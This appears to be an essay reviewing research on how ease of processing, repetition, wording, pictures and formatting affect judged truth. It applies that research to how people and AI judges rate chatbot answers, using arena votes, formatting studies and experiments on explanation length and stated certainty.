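It is mildly pleasant to process a claim easily, and people might take that pleasure as a sign that the claim is true. If so, repeating a claim should make people more willing to give it a favourable verdict such as "true", but not an unfavourable one such as "fake news".

Corneille, Mierop and Unkelbach (2020), in *Repetition Increases both the Perceived Truth and Fakeness of Information*, tested this by changing the question. In their largest experiment on fake news, 152 people read statements and then judged whether each had been used as fake news on social media. They said yes to 56% of repeated statements and 41% of new ones. Perhaps ease makes people readier to say yes to anything, so a further experiment asked 200 people a simpler question:

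| Question | "Yes" to repeated statements | "Yes" to new statements |
|---|---|---|
| Is this statement true? | 69% | 51% |
| Is this statement false? | 40% | 48% |

In experiments by Corneille and colleagues, repeating a statement made people more likely to agree that it was true and less likely to agree that it was false, so repetition does not simply make people agree more often. It also made them more likely to agree that the statement had been used as fake news. The researchers conclude that people interpret ease according to context, and associate it with fake news on social media, where fake news spreads widely. This fits the explanation that people learn what ease signals, but there is a simpler one. A sense of having seen a statement before was relevant evidence that it had been in circulation, and so that it might have been used as fake news. The experiments also did not test whether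 people had learned any link between ease and fake news.

In another study, people who had watched a film that put them in a bad mood no longer rated easy-to-read statements as truer. Unkelbach, Bayer and colleagues (2011) varied whether the statements were positive or negative and found no difference in the effect of repetition. They regarded this result as preliminary, since failing to find a difference is weak evidence that there is none.

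In *The face of illusory truth*, Stump, Wüstenberg and colleagues (2025) looked for signs of the feeling of easy processing in the faces of 75 students, using electrodes to record the muscles that draw the eyebrows into a frown, raise them, and lift the corners of the mouth. The students first sorted statements by topic. They then judged whether statements were true in two sessions, one ten minutes later and one a week later, each mixing new statements with different ones from the sorting task. According to the fitted model, a typical student judged about 54% of new statements and 75% of repeated ones true after ten minutes, and 57% and 64% after a week.

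At ten minutes, the students frowned and raised their eyebrows less at repeated statements than at new ones, but they did not smile more. They were also more likely to call a statement true when they frowned less at it. After a week, repetition had no detectable effect on any of the three facial muscles, although it still raised judged truth.

This shows that repetition changes people's response to a statement before they answer. It is weaker evidence that pleasure causes the effect. The frowning muscle reacts to mental effort as well as bad mood, so less frowning may only mean that repeated statements took less work. Frowning also accounted for little of the effect. When Stump and colleagues added activity in the three muscles to their statistical model for the ten-minute judgments, the coefficient for repetition fell only from 0.924 to 0.899.

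None of the five explanations covers all these findings. *The robustness of repetition-based illusory truth and certainty effects* mentions analyses of response times that also suggest several processes are involved. In these analyses, repetition helped people take in a statement, inclined them towards accepting it, and made evidence for their answer build up faster. Repetition can draw on memories, links between ideas and earlier acceptance, while clear print on a first reading can offer only ease, any pleasure that comes with it, and perhaps a false sense of familiarity. This may be why training reversed the effect of print more readily than the effect of repetition.

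### Noticing where the ease comes from

People rely less on ease once they notice an irrelevant cause for it. Psychologists call this discounting. According to Schwarz, a hard-to-read typeface stops affecting readers' opinions of what a text describes when they realise that the typeface caused the difficulty. Similarly, people in a bad mood judge unrelated things more harshly, but not if they put the mood down to rainy weather.

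People can also discount familiarity. When asked which of two cities is larger, people often choose the one they recognise. This usually works, because newspapers mention large cities more often. But Reber and Unkelbach report that people stop relying on recognition when they know a city for some reason other than its size, as they do Chernobyl for its nuclear accident.

Conversely, people can give ease more weight when something feels easy despite an apparent obstacle. Schwarz describes an experiment in which ease of recall had more influence on people who heard supposedly distracting music.

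Repetition also has less effect when people have a reason to discount their feelings. In an earlier experiment that Stump and colleagues describe, repetition had a smaller effect on the judgments of participants who had received an irrelevant explanation for any change in their feelings during the session. This favours explanations in which people consult a feeling when they judge. If they had believed the statements on first reading, a new explanation for their feelings should have made no difference.

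But discounting requires people to connect the feeling of ease with its cause when they judge a statement, and they often fail to. In the facial-muscle study, everyone knew beforehand that some statements would be false, so remembering a statement from the first part was no reason to believe it. Repetition still had its largest effect after ten minutes, when people should have remembered the first part best. Even someone who discounts ease has only set aside a poor reason to believe the claim, and still has to find out whether it is true.

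### When ease is good evidence

The influence of ease may look like a plain error, but trusting ease can be reasonable. Whether it is depends on cue validity, which is how much a cue tells one about whether a claim is true. Bayes' rule gives the calculation:

> P(true | easy) = P(easy | true) × P(true) / [P(easy | true) × P(true) + P(easy | false) × P(false)]

Ease of reading is a sign of truth only when true claims read easily more often than false ones. Take 100 true and 100 false claims, and suppose that 70 of the true ones and 40 of the false ones read easily. Of the 110 easy claims, 70 are true, so an easy claim has a 64% chance of being true. A difficult one has only a 33% chance, since 30 of the 90 difficult claims are true. If instead 95 of the true claims and 95 of the false ones read easily, an easy claim has a 50% chance of being true, the same as before anyone read it.

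Reber and Unkelbach use the same rule to defend reliance on ease. They consider only statements a person has met before, and assume that repetition makes true and false ones equally easy to process. Under that assumption, the probability that an easy statement is true equals the share of true statements among those the person has met. They argue that if this share is above half, people who rely on ease will be right more often than chance, and so are justified in relying on it.

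Reber and Unkelbach give several reasons for thinking that most statements people hear or read are true. Speakers generally try to say what they believe. The Great Pyramid has one correct height and many possible wrong ones, so the correct figure should come up more often than any particular error. True statements also agree with one another, which makes them easier to process. As partial evidence, they cite a comparison of cancer information on Wikipedia and on a professionally reviewed site, which found errors in under 2% of cases on both. Those are unusually careful sources, and Reber and Unkelbach acknowledge that nobody has measured the share of true statements in everyday life.

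Their worked example assumes that 90% of easy statements are true and that people accept 60% of them, about the rate in one of Unkelbach's experiments. People are then right 58% of the time: 0.9 × 0.6 for the true statements they accept, plus 0.1 × 0.4 for the false ones they reject. That is better than chance, but accepting every statement would make them right 90% of the time. The example therefore justifies trusting the statements people encounter, but not trusting easy ones more than difficult ones, because the simplifying assumption has removed any difference between them.

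Ease of processing becomes informative when it separates statements people have encountered from the far larger number they haven't. One of the article's reviewers imagined that only one in 1,000 possible statements is true, and that a third of the true statements feel easy to process, compared with one in 1,000 of the false ones. An easy statement then has a 25% chance of being true. That is 250 times the chance for a statement picked at random, though it is still probably false.

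How reliably ease of processing signals truth also depends on who makes the claims. *The illusory-truth effect and its absence under accuracy-focused processing are robust* notes that relying on familiar claims makes sense for people who mostly deal with honest sources, but that advertisers can exploit the habit by repeating misleading claims. Each repetition makes a false claim easier to process but no more likely to be true, so the difference in ease between true and false claims shrinks.

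One can make a similar argument about polish. Clear, correct and well-organised writing used to take skill and time. A writer who took that trouble may also have been more likely to know the subject or check the facts. If so, polish was some indication of a text's accuracy, though not evidence for any particular claim. The argument is plausible, but its strength depends on how often careful and careless writers each produced polished text. Advertisers and swindlers could always pay for good prose. Software that polishes any text with almost no effort weakens the signal further, because careless work can now look as good as careful work, so the example's 70% and 40% both move towards 95%.

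This does not mean that readers should give every polished answer a 50% chance of being right. The 50% came from assuming that true and false claims were equally common to begin with. Suppose instead that a source is right 90% of the time on questions of a certain kind:

| Source is right | True claims that read easily | False claims that read easily | Chance that an easy claim is true |
|---|---|---|---|
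| 50% of the time | 70% | 40% | 64% |
| 50% of the time | 95% | 95% | 50% |
| 90% of the time | 70% | 40% | 94% |
| 90% of the time | 95% | 95% | 90% |

In the last row, the reader can't tell from the prose whether a claim is true, but a claim from this source still deserves 90% trust, entirely because of the source's record. A second source that writes equally well but is right only half the time deserves 50% trust, and a reader who judges only by the prose can't tell the two sources apart.

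## Ease without repetition: print, wording and layout

Someone who asks a chatbot a new question usually gets an answer they have never read before, so any ease they feel has to come from the print, the wording, the layout or their own knowledge of the subject. Scholl, Greifeneder and Bless (2014) reviewed the conditions under which this kind of ease affects judged truth in *When Fluency Signals Truth*, and they knew of only two studies that had tested any of these conditions directly. One was the study in which a film put people in a bad mood, and the other varied how abruptly the print became easier or harder to read. Several of the best-known experiments on the subject measured something other than truth, such as how intelligent an author seemed.

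### Clear and faint print

Reber and Schwarz (1999) reported the original experiment on print in *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*. They showed 229 students 32 statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" on a white screen. Half named well-known cities and the rest obscure ones. Some statements appeared in blue or red, which are easy to read against white, and others in green, yellow or light blue, which are harder to read. The students judged the harder-to-read statements true at about the rate expected by chance, and the easier ones significantly more often than chance.

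The colour of a sentence has no bearing on where Osorno is, so the result clearly shows form affecting judged truth. But the effect was small, at 0.13 standard deviations, about a third of Ye and colleagues' estimate for repetition. It would be less than three points on the 100-point scale used earlier.

Other experiments on print have found effects of very different sizes. Parks and Toth varied how easy statements were to read and found no significant overall effect on judged truth. Hansen and colleagues found an effect of 0.51. Unkelbach found effects above 1, but in an experiment that first trained people with feedback. Scholl and colleagues also found that people relied more on contrast when feedback had shown that it worked. Effects found after such training show how much people can use the clarity of print, and they probably use it less without training.

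The most recent evidence is less favourable. Aktepe and Heck (2025), in *Revisiting the effect of discrepant perceptual fluency on truth judgments*, ran two online studies modelled on Hansen and colleagues' study. Colours look different on different screens, so they asked some participants to calibrate the colours first. Participants read high-contrast statements faster than low-contrast ones but did not judge them truer. Aktepe and Heck then combined their results with the published studies in a meta-analysis and concluded that the effect of contrast may be less robust than psychologists had thought.

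People read the faint print more slowly but trusted it just as much. The slower reading rules out the most obvious explanation for the null result, that the print was not faint enough. In 2018, Schwarz described the influence of contrast, typeface, rhyme and pictures on judgments of truth as "reliable and often sizeable". That now looks too strong, at least for contrast. The effect of contrast may be real, but it is probably small under ordinary conditions.

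Print contrast is also unlikely to explain trust in AI answers, since chatbots use clear type and so do most of the websites people might read instead. The print experiments are useful mainly as a test of the general idea that people are more likely to judge a statement true when it is easier to process, because they change only how hard the statement is to see.

### Rhymes and long words

Wording is closer to what makes an AI answer polished, but it is harder to vary without changing anything else. McGlone and Tofighbakhsh (2000) collected little-known rhyming sayings, such as "What sobriety conceals, alcohol reveals", and wrote non-rhyming versions, such as "What sobriety conceals, alcohol unmasks". People rated the rhyming versions as more accurate descriptions of human behaviour. The difference shrank when the researchers told people to separate a saying's claim from its wording.

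Rhyme may make a sentence easier to process, but it also makes the sentence sound like a proverb, and people may trust proverbs because they seem to carry the experience of earlier generations. The experiment cannot separate these explanations. Filkuková and Klempe (2013) later found that people rated rhyming advertising slogans as more trustworthy and persuasive than non-rhyming versions. This supports the general finding, though rating a slogan as persuasive is not the same as judging it true.

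In one experiment, Oppenheimer (2006) replaced many of the words in essays by applicants to a graduate programme with longer synonyms. Readers thought whoever wrote the wordier versions was less intelligent. Swapping in synonyms can make prose clumsy, so readers may have been penalising bad writing rather than difficult writing. Oppenheimer partly dealt with this by comparing two published translations of the same passage by Descartes, and readers again thought less of the author when the text was harder. These results don't show that readers found the claims less true.

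Markowitz (2024) did a similar study with AI-written text, using GPT-4 to summarize scientific papers for the general public. The AI summaries were simpler than the journal's published ones. People who read them understood the research better and rated the scientists as more credible and trustworthy, but less intelligent. Oppenheimer's readers, by contrast, had rated writers who used simple wording as more intelligent. Perhaps people expect difficult language from scientists and take plain language as a sign of lower intelligence, but see long words in an application essay as showing off.

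Markowitz's results support simpler writing, since readers learned more from it. But they are weak evidence of inflation, because readers rated the scientists rather than the claims. The two summaries of each paper also came from different writers, so they may have differed in which findings they included and how cautiously they described them.

### Simple and complex sentences

Schmidt and Heck (2024), in *The relevance of syntactic complexity for truth judgments*, ran a better test of wording. They wrote a simple and a complex version of each trivia statement and asked people online to judge whether the statements were true. In the first two experiments, people took longer to judge the complex versions but were just as likely to believe them. In the same experiments, people were more likely to believe repeated statements, so the method could detect an effect on these participants' judgments.

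Someone could still defend the idea that ease raises judged truth by supposing that people noticed the complicated grammar, blamed it for the difficulty and discounted the feeling. In a doctoral thesis, *The Repetition-Based Truth Effect*, Schmidt (2025) points out that no result could then count against the theory, because a rise in judged truth would support it and the absence of a rise would be attributed to discounting.

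A third experiment tested the discounting explanation by varying how noticeable the differences in complexity were. It also used improved statements of equal length. People were slightly more likely to judge the simple versions true, whether or not the differences were easy to notice. Simple syntax may have a small effect, but discounting does not seem to explain why it did not appear in the earlier experiments.

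Hansen and Wänke (2010) reported that people judged trivia statements truer when they used concrete verbs, which describe something a person could picture, than when they used abstract ones. Henderson, Vallée-Tourangeau and Simons (2019) repeated the experiment, registering their plan in advance, and found no convincing evidence of the effect.

All these studies used single sentences, sayings or short passages. Small effects of wording could add up over an AI answer of several paragraphs, or they could fade as the reader gets used to the style.

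### Accents and bad recordings

Lev-Ari and Keysar (2010) played people recordings of trivia statements read by native English speakers and by people with foreign accents. They told listeners that the experimenters had written the statements and the speakers were only reading them out. This was meant to rule out the explanation that listeners distrusted the statements because they thought foreigners knew less. Listeners still rated the statements as less true when the speaker had an accent. In a second experiment, listeners knew the study was about accents and difficulty of understanding, and they corrected for a mild accent but not for a heavy one.

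Souza and Markman (2013) looked for the same effect in a series of experiments in the United States, and Stocker (2017) looked for it in Switzerland, but neither found that accent affected judged truth. Even a successful replication would leave some doubt about the cause, because listeners' attitude to the speaker may still influence their judgments when they are told that the speaker did not write the statements.

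Newman and Schwarz (2018) avoided this problem by changing the recording instead of the speaker. They made some recordings of scientists' talks and radio interviews sound worse. People who heard the poor recordings thought less of both the scientist and the research, although the words were the same. This is stronger evidence than the accent studies for an effect of physical presentation, but the ratings covered things like the quality and importance of the research, and a listener can think a study unimportant without doubting its result. Poor sound might also suggest that the scientist or the organisers were careless, and that inference could lower the ratings even if difficulty in listening had no effect itself.

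### Pictures that prove nothing

A picture can make a claim easier to imagine without giving evidence for it. Schwarz describes an experiment in which Newman and colleagues (2012) asked people about celebrities such as the Australian singer Nick Cave. Some people judged the claim that he was alive, and others the claim that he was dead. Both claims seemed truer with a photograph of Cave beside them. Since the claims contradict each other, the photograph cannot have raised belief by showing which was true.

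*The photo-truthiness effect* (King-Nyberg, 2025) gives the usual explanation that a related picture makes a claim easier to process and brings related ideas to mind. The related ideas may matter more than the ease. In another of Newman and colleagues' experiments, people were more likely to believe that macadamia nuts belong to the same evolutionary family as peaches when they saw a picture of macadamia nuts. Someone might notice that the nuts are round and have a hard shell, like a peach stone, and wrongly treat this as evidence for the claim. They could make that mistake without any feeling of ease.

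Several later experiments have reproduced the photograph effect, so it is one of the more dependable findings about first reading. It applies directly to AI answers that include images. In text-only answers, a vivid example or comparison could have a similar effect, because it also helps readers picture what a claim is about.

### Headings, lists and bold type

None of these experiments varied headings, bullet points or bold type, the most visible differences between the two capybara answers. The likely effect of this formatting on judged truth has to be inferred from other evidence, and one could argue that it makes claims seem either more or less true.

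A heading could make claims easier to accept because it introduces their topic first. In the experiment on a hen's body temperature, merely coming across the topic beforehand had this effect.

Layout that makes a text easier to read may also make its errors easier to find. A reader who knows about marsupials has to search a dense paragraph for a mistake about them, but in a list the mistake may have its own line. Lists can also hide bad reasoning, because turning an argument into bullet points often removes words such as "because" and "unless", and a reader may not notice that one point does not follow from another. The effect of layout could therefore depend on whether an answer gets a fact wrong or reasons badly.

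People who vote on pairs of AI answers often favour the more heavily formatted one, but they may find it more useful rather than more believable. To test whether formatting makes claims seem truer, a study would have to vary only the layout and ask readers to rate the truth of individual claims, some of them false.

### Reasons that come to mind easily

Readers can also find it easy or hard to think of reasons for believing a claim. Psychologists call this ease of retrieval. In the classic experiments, people who have to list many arguments for a position end up favouring it less than people who list only a few, apparently because they take the difficulty of finding arguments as a sign that the position is weak.

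*Limits of the Ease-of-Retrieval Effect in Real and Fake News Credibility Judgments* (2026), a preprint, applies this idea to news. In its first experiment, 128 people read six headlines, three real and three fake, which an earlier group had found neither clearly credible nor clearly incredible. For each headline, participants wrote either two or six reasons why it might be true, or two or six reasons why it might be false. They then rated its credibility from 1 to 9.

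Writing six reasons felt harder than writing two (median difficulty 8.00 out of 9 versus 6.83) and took much longer, but it made no reliable difference to how credible people found the headlines. Which side they argued mattered much more. People who had argued that the headlines were true rated their credibility at 4.92 on average, compared with 3.65 for those who had argued that they were false. They may have talked themselves into these views or guessed what the researchers expected. A second experiment, with 135 people, gave some participants only 20 seconds per reason, which was meant to make them rely more on their feelings. The number of reasons still made no reliable difference.

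Among participants who had written reasons for believing the headlines without a time limit, the two-reason and six-reason groups differed by only 0.08 standard deviations. This comparison had an 86% chance of detecting an effect of about 0.53, which implies around 65 people per group and a margin of error of about a third of a standard deviation either way. The experiments are therefore evidence against a large effect, but they could easily have missed one as small as Reber and Schwarz found for print.

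Another cause for caution is that participants found even two reasons fairly hard to think of, so the experiments compared a difficult task with a very difficult one. Each participant also did only one of the two tasks, and so had nothing to compare its difficulty with. According to one line of research, that alone could remove the effect.

### Easier than what?

Wänke and Hansen (2015), in *Relative Processing Fluency*, argue that people respond less to how easy something is to process than to whether it is easier than what came before or what they expected. They compare this to lifting a barbell. Someone who expects a heavy barbell hardly notices the weight when it is heavy, but notices at once if the barbell is made of light plastic. A change is easier to detect than a steady state and more likely to mean that something needs attention.

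Hansen, Dechêne and Wänke tested this for print in 2008. They showed people a series of statements in high or low contrast, followed by one whose contrast either matched the others or differed from them. People judged a clear final statement truer than a faint one, but only when its contrast differed from that of the statements before it. This suggests that clear print doesn't make a sentence more believable when the rest of the page is just as clear.

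The same seems to apply to repetition. Dechêne, Stahl and colleagues (2009), in *Mix me a list*, had some people judge a mixture of repeated and new statements, as is usual, and others judge only repeated ones. Repetition strongly affected judged truth in the mixed lists but had no effect in the lists of repeated statements. The results were similar when people rated how much they liked things they had seen before.

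Wänke and Hansen think this also explains a result in the 2010 meta-analysis by Dechêne and colleagues. The effect was larger when old statements were compared with new ones than when the same statements were compared before and after repetition. If part of the effect comes from contrast, the old statements may make the new ones beside them seem harder to process, and so less true.

Expectations can also provide a comparison. In one of Hansen and Wänke's experiments, participants completed four tasks that became steadily harder or easier, which led them to expect the next task to be hard or easy. They then listed two or eight arguments for or against voting over the internet. The number of arguments affected their opinions only when the listing task was easier or harder than they had expected. People who listed two arguments reported the same degree of ease whether or not they had expected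 it. Wänke and Hansen conclude that surprise led people to treat the feeling as more informative, but did not make it stronger.

Photographs fit this account as well. In a 2015 study by Newman and colleagues, related photographs made people more likely to judge claims true when each person saw some claims with photographs and some without. The photographs had no effect when one group saw a photograph with every claim and another group saw none.

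### How strong is the contrast requirement?

These results come from several kinds of experiment, but the evidence from print is now in doubt. Aktepe and Heck tried to reproduce the finding of Hansen and colleagues, varying how many statements people saw before the print contrast changed. Sudden changes affected judged truth no more than contrast itself did. The claim that statements must differ from one another would therefore have to rest mainly on the studies of repetition and photographs.

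The meta-analysis by Ye and colleagues compares two designs for testing the effect of repetition. In most experiments, each person judges both repeated and new statements, and the average effect was 0.38 (95% interval 0.30 to 0.45, from 361 effect sizes). In a few, one group judges only repeated statements and another only new ones. The average effect there was 0.17, but it came from only five effect sizes and its interval ran from −0.28 to 0.61. The difference between the designs was not statistically significant.

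An interval that wide is compatible with no effect or with one larger than usual. The lack of significance is therefore not evidence that the two designs give the same result, and the lower average does not prove that repetition needs contrast. The figures also concern only repetition, so they do not directly measure the effect of polish on a first reading.

Even if effects shrink when each person sees only one kind of statement, the reason may be how people use rating scales. Suppose someone judges 40 statements and assumes that about half are true. If half are repeated, the person can call those true. If all 40 are repeated, the person may still call about 20 true, to match that assumption. Repetition could then make every statement more convincing without changing the average rating. The same could happen with polished answers, and an experiment that collected only ratings would not detect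 it.

### When every answer is polished

If ease matters mainly by comparison, polish should influence people less when they read only polished AI answers than when they also read rougher text. A reader who looks up a medical question and finds a well-organised chatbot answer next to a rambling forum post may trust the chatbot's answer more because it is much easier to read. If the reader instead asks five questions in a row and gets five equally tidy answers, polish gives no reason to trust one more than another.

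Readers can compare a text with what they expected as well as with other text on the screen. Someone who expects an explanation of pension rules to be difficult may be struck by how easily a chatbot's version reads. This surprise should wear off with use. A person who has read hundreds of such answers will expect the next one to be easy too, and may notice only the rare one that is badly written. The main effect would then be to make a correct but clumsy answer look less reliable than it is.

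Experience would not necessarily make that person's trust more accurate. They might still overrate the chatbot because they trust the company behind it, because the answers sound confident, or because they have rarely caught a mistake. Getting used to polished text would remove only the overrating that depends on the text seeming unusually easy to read.

This also affects how far experiments on AI answers apply to ordinary use. A study that shows each person both plain and polished answers creates a contrast that chatbot users may seldom see, so it could exaggerate the effect on them. Giving each person only one version is more realistic, but it takes many more participants because people differ in how generously they rate things. A researcher would need about 930 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.13, the size Reber and Schwarz found for print.

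Unlike regular users, the raters who help train language models compare answers in pairs. If contrast matters, polish could influence their choices, and so what models learn to write, even if it has little effect on the people who later read the models' answers.

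## What form does to ratings of AI answers

Much of the evidence on how people respond to the form of AI answers comes from websites called arenas. A visitor types a question, gets answers from two anonymous AI models side by side, and votes for the better one. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote, so a company's reputation should have little influence. With enough votes, the operators can rank the models, and researchers can check whether winning answers tend to be longer or more heavily formatted.

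### Votes between two answers

Arenas usually turn votes into rankings with a method from 1952 called the Bradley-Terry model. It gives each AI model a strength and assumes that the chance of winning depends on the difference between the two strengths. To study form, researchers add terms for differences in style:

> odds that A wins = exp(strength of A − strength of B + γ₁d₁ + γ₂d₂ + …)

Odds are the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing, so odds of 1.5 mean a 60% chance. Each d is the amount by which answer A exceeds answer B on some feature, such as bold type, and each γ describes how strongly that feature goes with winning. The model strengths and γ values are the ones that best fit the votes. Suppose A's model would win 60% of the time if the two answers looked alike. If extra bold type raises A's odds by 11%, they go from 1.5 to about 1.67, and its chance of winning rises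 to 62.5%.

LMArena, which ranks chatbots by users' votes, first adjusted its ranking for style in 2024. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang added terms for length and markdown, the simple code chatbots use for headings, lists and bold type. The ranking changed, but they could not tell whether style had misled voters or was a sign of better answers.

The French government runs a similar arena called Compar:IA. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, analysed about 137,000 French-language votes from it, covering 116 models and leaving out ties. They measured only the text that a voter could see at the moment of voting, and they added features to the equation in stages. The table shows how much higher the odds of winning were for an answer that led by one standard deviation on each feature:

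| Feature | Alone | With other formatting | With length and language too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold type | 27.0% | 19.0% | 11.0% |
| Headings | 22.3% | 9.1% | 6.8% |
| Lists | 16.8% | 6.6% | 1.7% (not significant) |
| Emoji | 8.8% | 3.5% | 3.3% |
| Code blocks | 4.8% | 0.8% (not significant) | 2.4% |
| Length | – | – | 8.3% |
| Vocabulary variety | – | – | 16.8% |

Most of the figures shrink from left to right because long answers also tend to contain more bold type, headings and lists. Since these features usually occur together, the figure for each one depends on which others the equation includes. Lists seem to matter a good deal when they are the only feature in the equation and hardly at all when all the others are included. Zilinskas and colleagues found that the figures for bold type and vocabulary variety changed least between versions of the equation.

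Even these advantages are modest. Between two equally strong models, an answer would win 52.6% of the time if it had one standard deviation more bold type, 53.9% if it had one standard deviation more vocabulary variety, and 52.0% if it were one standard deviation longer.

Vocabulary variety is the share of different words within a moving window of 50 words, so it is high when an answer repeats few words. It is almost unrelated to the answer's length. High variety might reflect better writing, or just a more specific answer with more technical terms.

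Readability formulas, which estimate difficulty from features such as word and sentence length, only weakly predicted votes. Neither the formula designed for French nor the widely used Flesch-Kincaid formula was significantly linked to winning. A third formula gave a figure of 3.4%, but the three overlap so much that Zilinskas and colleagues do not interpret it separately. If people simply voted for the answer that was easier to read, these scores should have predicted the votes better. However, two of the three formulas come from research on English, and none measures how easy a reader finds the text.

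Bold type mattered less in longer conversations. In the full equation, its advantage was 15.8% when people voted after one question and 3.1% when they voted after several. The advantage of varied vocabulary hardly changed, from 16.2% to 13.7%. People who have seen several answers from each model have more evidence to judge by, so they may rely less on visual cues. But voters chose whether to continue, so the two groups may also have differed in their questions and in the quality of the early answers.

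Zilinskas and colleagues found an advantage for bold type in all 14 subjects they examined separately. It was largest for politics (64%), law (44%) and health (36%), and smallest for education (15%). The equation behind these figures doesn't adjust for length or language, and the estimates for subjects with less data have wide margins of error, so the order is uncertain.

### What a vote measures

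Arena votes show which answer people prefer, which may not be the one they think is more accurate. The votes alone therefore can't show that formatting makes people overrate an answer's accuracy.

Length is especially hard to interpret because a longer answer may be more complete. An answer about renewing a passport is both longer and better if it covers the fee and the photograph as well as the form. The Compar:IA data fit this explanation to some extent. Among answers of below-average length, one standard deviation of extra length went with 44.6% higher odds of winning, compared with only 6.3% among longer answers. A short answer is more likely to have left out something important, so adding to it should help more. The difference could also arise because voters lose patience with long answers.

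Formatting may also be a sign of quality. On Compar:IA, models that used more bold type, lists and headings tended to have higher ratings (a correlation of 0.60). Voters may like formatting, or the developers of the best models may also train them to format heavily.

One way to test this is to adjust the ranking for style and see whether it then agrees better with other measures of ability. Adjusting for all the measured features moved 36 of the 116 models by at least ten places. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b fell 48 places, and its GPT-5.3 rose 43. If style had only misled voters, the adjusted ranking should have been more accurate.

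But the adjusted ranking did not agree better with tests of what the models can do. For the 38 models that also appear in the Epoch Capabilities Index, a broad measure that combines many tests, the correlation with the index was 0.72 for the original ranking, 0.70 for the ranking adjusted for formatting, and 0.64 for the fully adjusted one. The original ranking also agreed better than the formatting-adjusted one with the six narrower tests that Zilinskas and colleagues used. All these differences were within the margin of error, so they do not show that the adjustment made the ranking worse, but they do count against treating everything it removes as bias.

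Some studies ask about trust instead of preference. Łajewska and Balog (2026), in *Trust Me on This*, showed people pairs of AI answers written from retrieved documents and asked which answer was more trustworthy. Many participants chose the lower-quality answer when it was clearer, more detailed or easier to act on. Judging trustworthiness is closer to judging accuracy than voting in an arena is. But detail and practical advice are part of an answer's content, so the choices cannot be attributed to form alone.

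Interviews suggest that some people accept an answer partly because of how it looks. In *Blending Queries and Conversations* (2025), participants completed search tasks with a search engine and a chatbot, and some accepted a chatbot's answer because it had the right format and sounded plausible. Another participant praised the AI's answers as more reliable but had got the task wrong. These remarks do not show how common such reasoning is or whether the same people would have rejected a plainer answer.

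### Changing only the layout or timing

Few experiments change only the formatting of an AI answer, though Zilinskas and colleagues call for them. Researchers more often add something to the answer. For example, *Beyond "Made with AI"* (2026) describes a test of evidence displays with 81 people.

*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) includes a very small test of layout. An AI model wrote pairs of answers that were meant to have equivalent content, one with markdown formatting and one in plain prose. Soumik and one volunteer each read 30 pairs, in random order, and chose the answer they would rather read and use. They picked the formatted answer 57% of the time, with a margin of error of about 13 percentage points, so the result is compatible with either no preference or a fairly strong one. The two readers agreed on only 53% of the pairs, which is close to chance.

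This does not contradict the Compar:IA results. Under the full equation, an answer that led an equally strong rival by one standard deviation on all of bold type, headings and lists would win about 55% of the time. A researcher would need about 780 votes to have an 80% chance of distinguishing that from an even split, and Soumik had 60. One of Soumik's two readers also knew the study's purpose, and both chose the answer they preferred, not the one they thought more accurate.

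On the same 30 pairs, most AI judges favored the formatted answer more clearly than the human readers did. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose it 97% of the time, Gemini 2.5 Flash 90%, Claude Sonnet 4 83% and Llama 3.3 73%. GPT-4o chose it 53% of the time, about as often as the human readers. Soumik ran these tests in 2025, and newer models may behave differently. Developers often use language models to compare answers because they are faster and cheaper than human raters. If developers train a model on the choices of judges like these, its answers could end up more heavily formatted than readers want.

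Developers can also change how an answer appears on screen without changing its words. *Thoughtful, Confused, or Untrustworthy* (2025) describes an online experiment in which people imagined writing with AI tools that displayed text at different speeds. Participants found text most comfortable to read at about 600 words a minute, slightly faster than average reading speed, and also rated its quality highest at that speed.

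Display speed does not change the quality of a text, so its effect on ratings is good evidence that presentation can influence how people judge AI text. It also fits the idea that people give higher ratings to text that is easier to read. But participants may have drawn conclusions from the speed itself, for example by taking slow text as a sign of a poor tool. They also rated writing quality, which can be high even when the claims are false.

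### Longer explanations and stated certainty

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues showed people questions with an AI model's answer and explanation, and asked for the probability that the answer was correct. Some questions were multiple-choice, on academic subjects, and others were short-answer trivia. The researchers chose questions on which the models varied in confidence, so between 50% and 63% of the answers were correct, depending on the model.

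In the main experiment on form, 179 people judged 40 answers each. The researchers prompted the models to write nine versions of each explanation, combining three levels of certainty with three lengths. Each version began with a phrase such as "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". The shortest versions gave only the answer and this statement of certainty, in about nine words. Middle-length versions added a brief reason and had a median of 24 to 34 words, depending on the model. The longest had a median of 64 to 115 words. Each person saw a question only once, and different people saw different versions of it.

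Longer explanations made people more confident that the answer was correct. Steyvers and colleagues report a Bayes factor of 25 for long explanations compared with short ones, and over 100 for short explanations compared with bare answers. A Bayes factor is how many times more likely the data are if there is a difference than if there is none, so it measures the strength of the evidence, not the size of the effect.

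To find out whether the extra text helped people recognise errors, the researchers used a measure of discrimination called the area under the curve, or AUC:

> AUC = share of pairs, each with one correct and one incorrect answer, in which the correct answer got the higher rating

Suppose someone gives two correct answers ratings of 90 and 60, and two incorrect ones 70 and 40. There are four ways to pair a correct answer with an incorrect one, and the correct answer has the higher rating in three of them, so the AUC is 0.75. Random ratings would give 0.5 on average, and perfect discrimination would give 1. Like the gap between average ratings, the AUC stays the same if every rating rises by 10 points.

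Given one right and one wrong answer, people rated the right one higher in 54 out of 100 pairs when they read long explanations (average AUC 0.54) and in 57 when they read no explanation (0.57). The Bayes factor was 0.23, so the data are about four times more likely if there is no difference between the two conditions. Longer explanations therefore seem to have raised people's confidence without making them better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

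This is some of the best evidence that the form of an AI answer can inflate its rating, because the answer itself stayed the same and people judged whether it was correct. But the longer explanations also contained more reasons, so people may have been responding to the number of words, the impression of effort, or arguments that sounded convincing. The evidence was stronger for adding a brief reason to a bare answer than for expanding that reason, which suggests that giving any reason may matter more than length. An experiment could separate these possibilities by padding some explanations with sentences that add no new reasons.

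Stated certainty also had a strong effect. People were most confident when an explanation began with "I am sure", less confident with "I am somewhat sure", and least confident with "I am not sure". All these differences had Bayes factors above 100. A few words about certainty can therefore change a rating without adding to the argument.

In this experiment, the stated certainty was unrelated to whether the answer was correct, which probably lowered the AUC for all the explanations. In a separate experiment with 122 people, the models explained their answers in their usual way, and the average AUC was between 0.59 and 0.60. The models' internal probabilities had an AUC of about 0.75 to 0.78, so they contained useful information about which answers were likely to be wrong, but the explanations conveyed little of it to readers.

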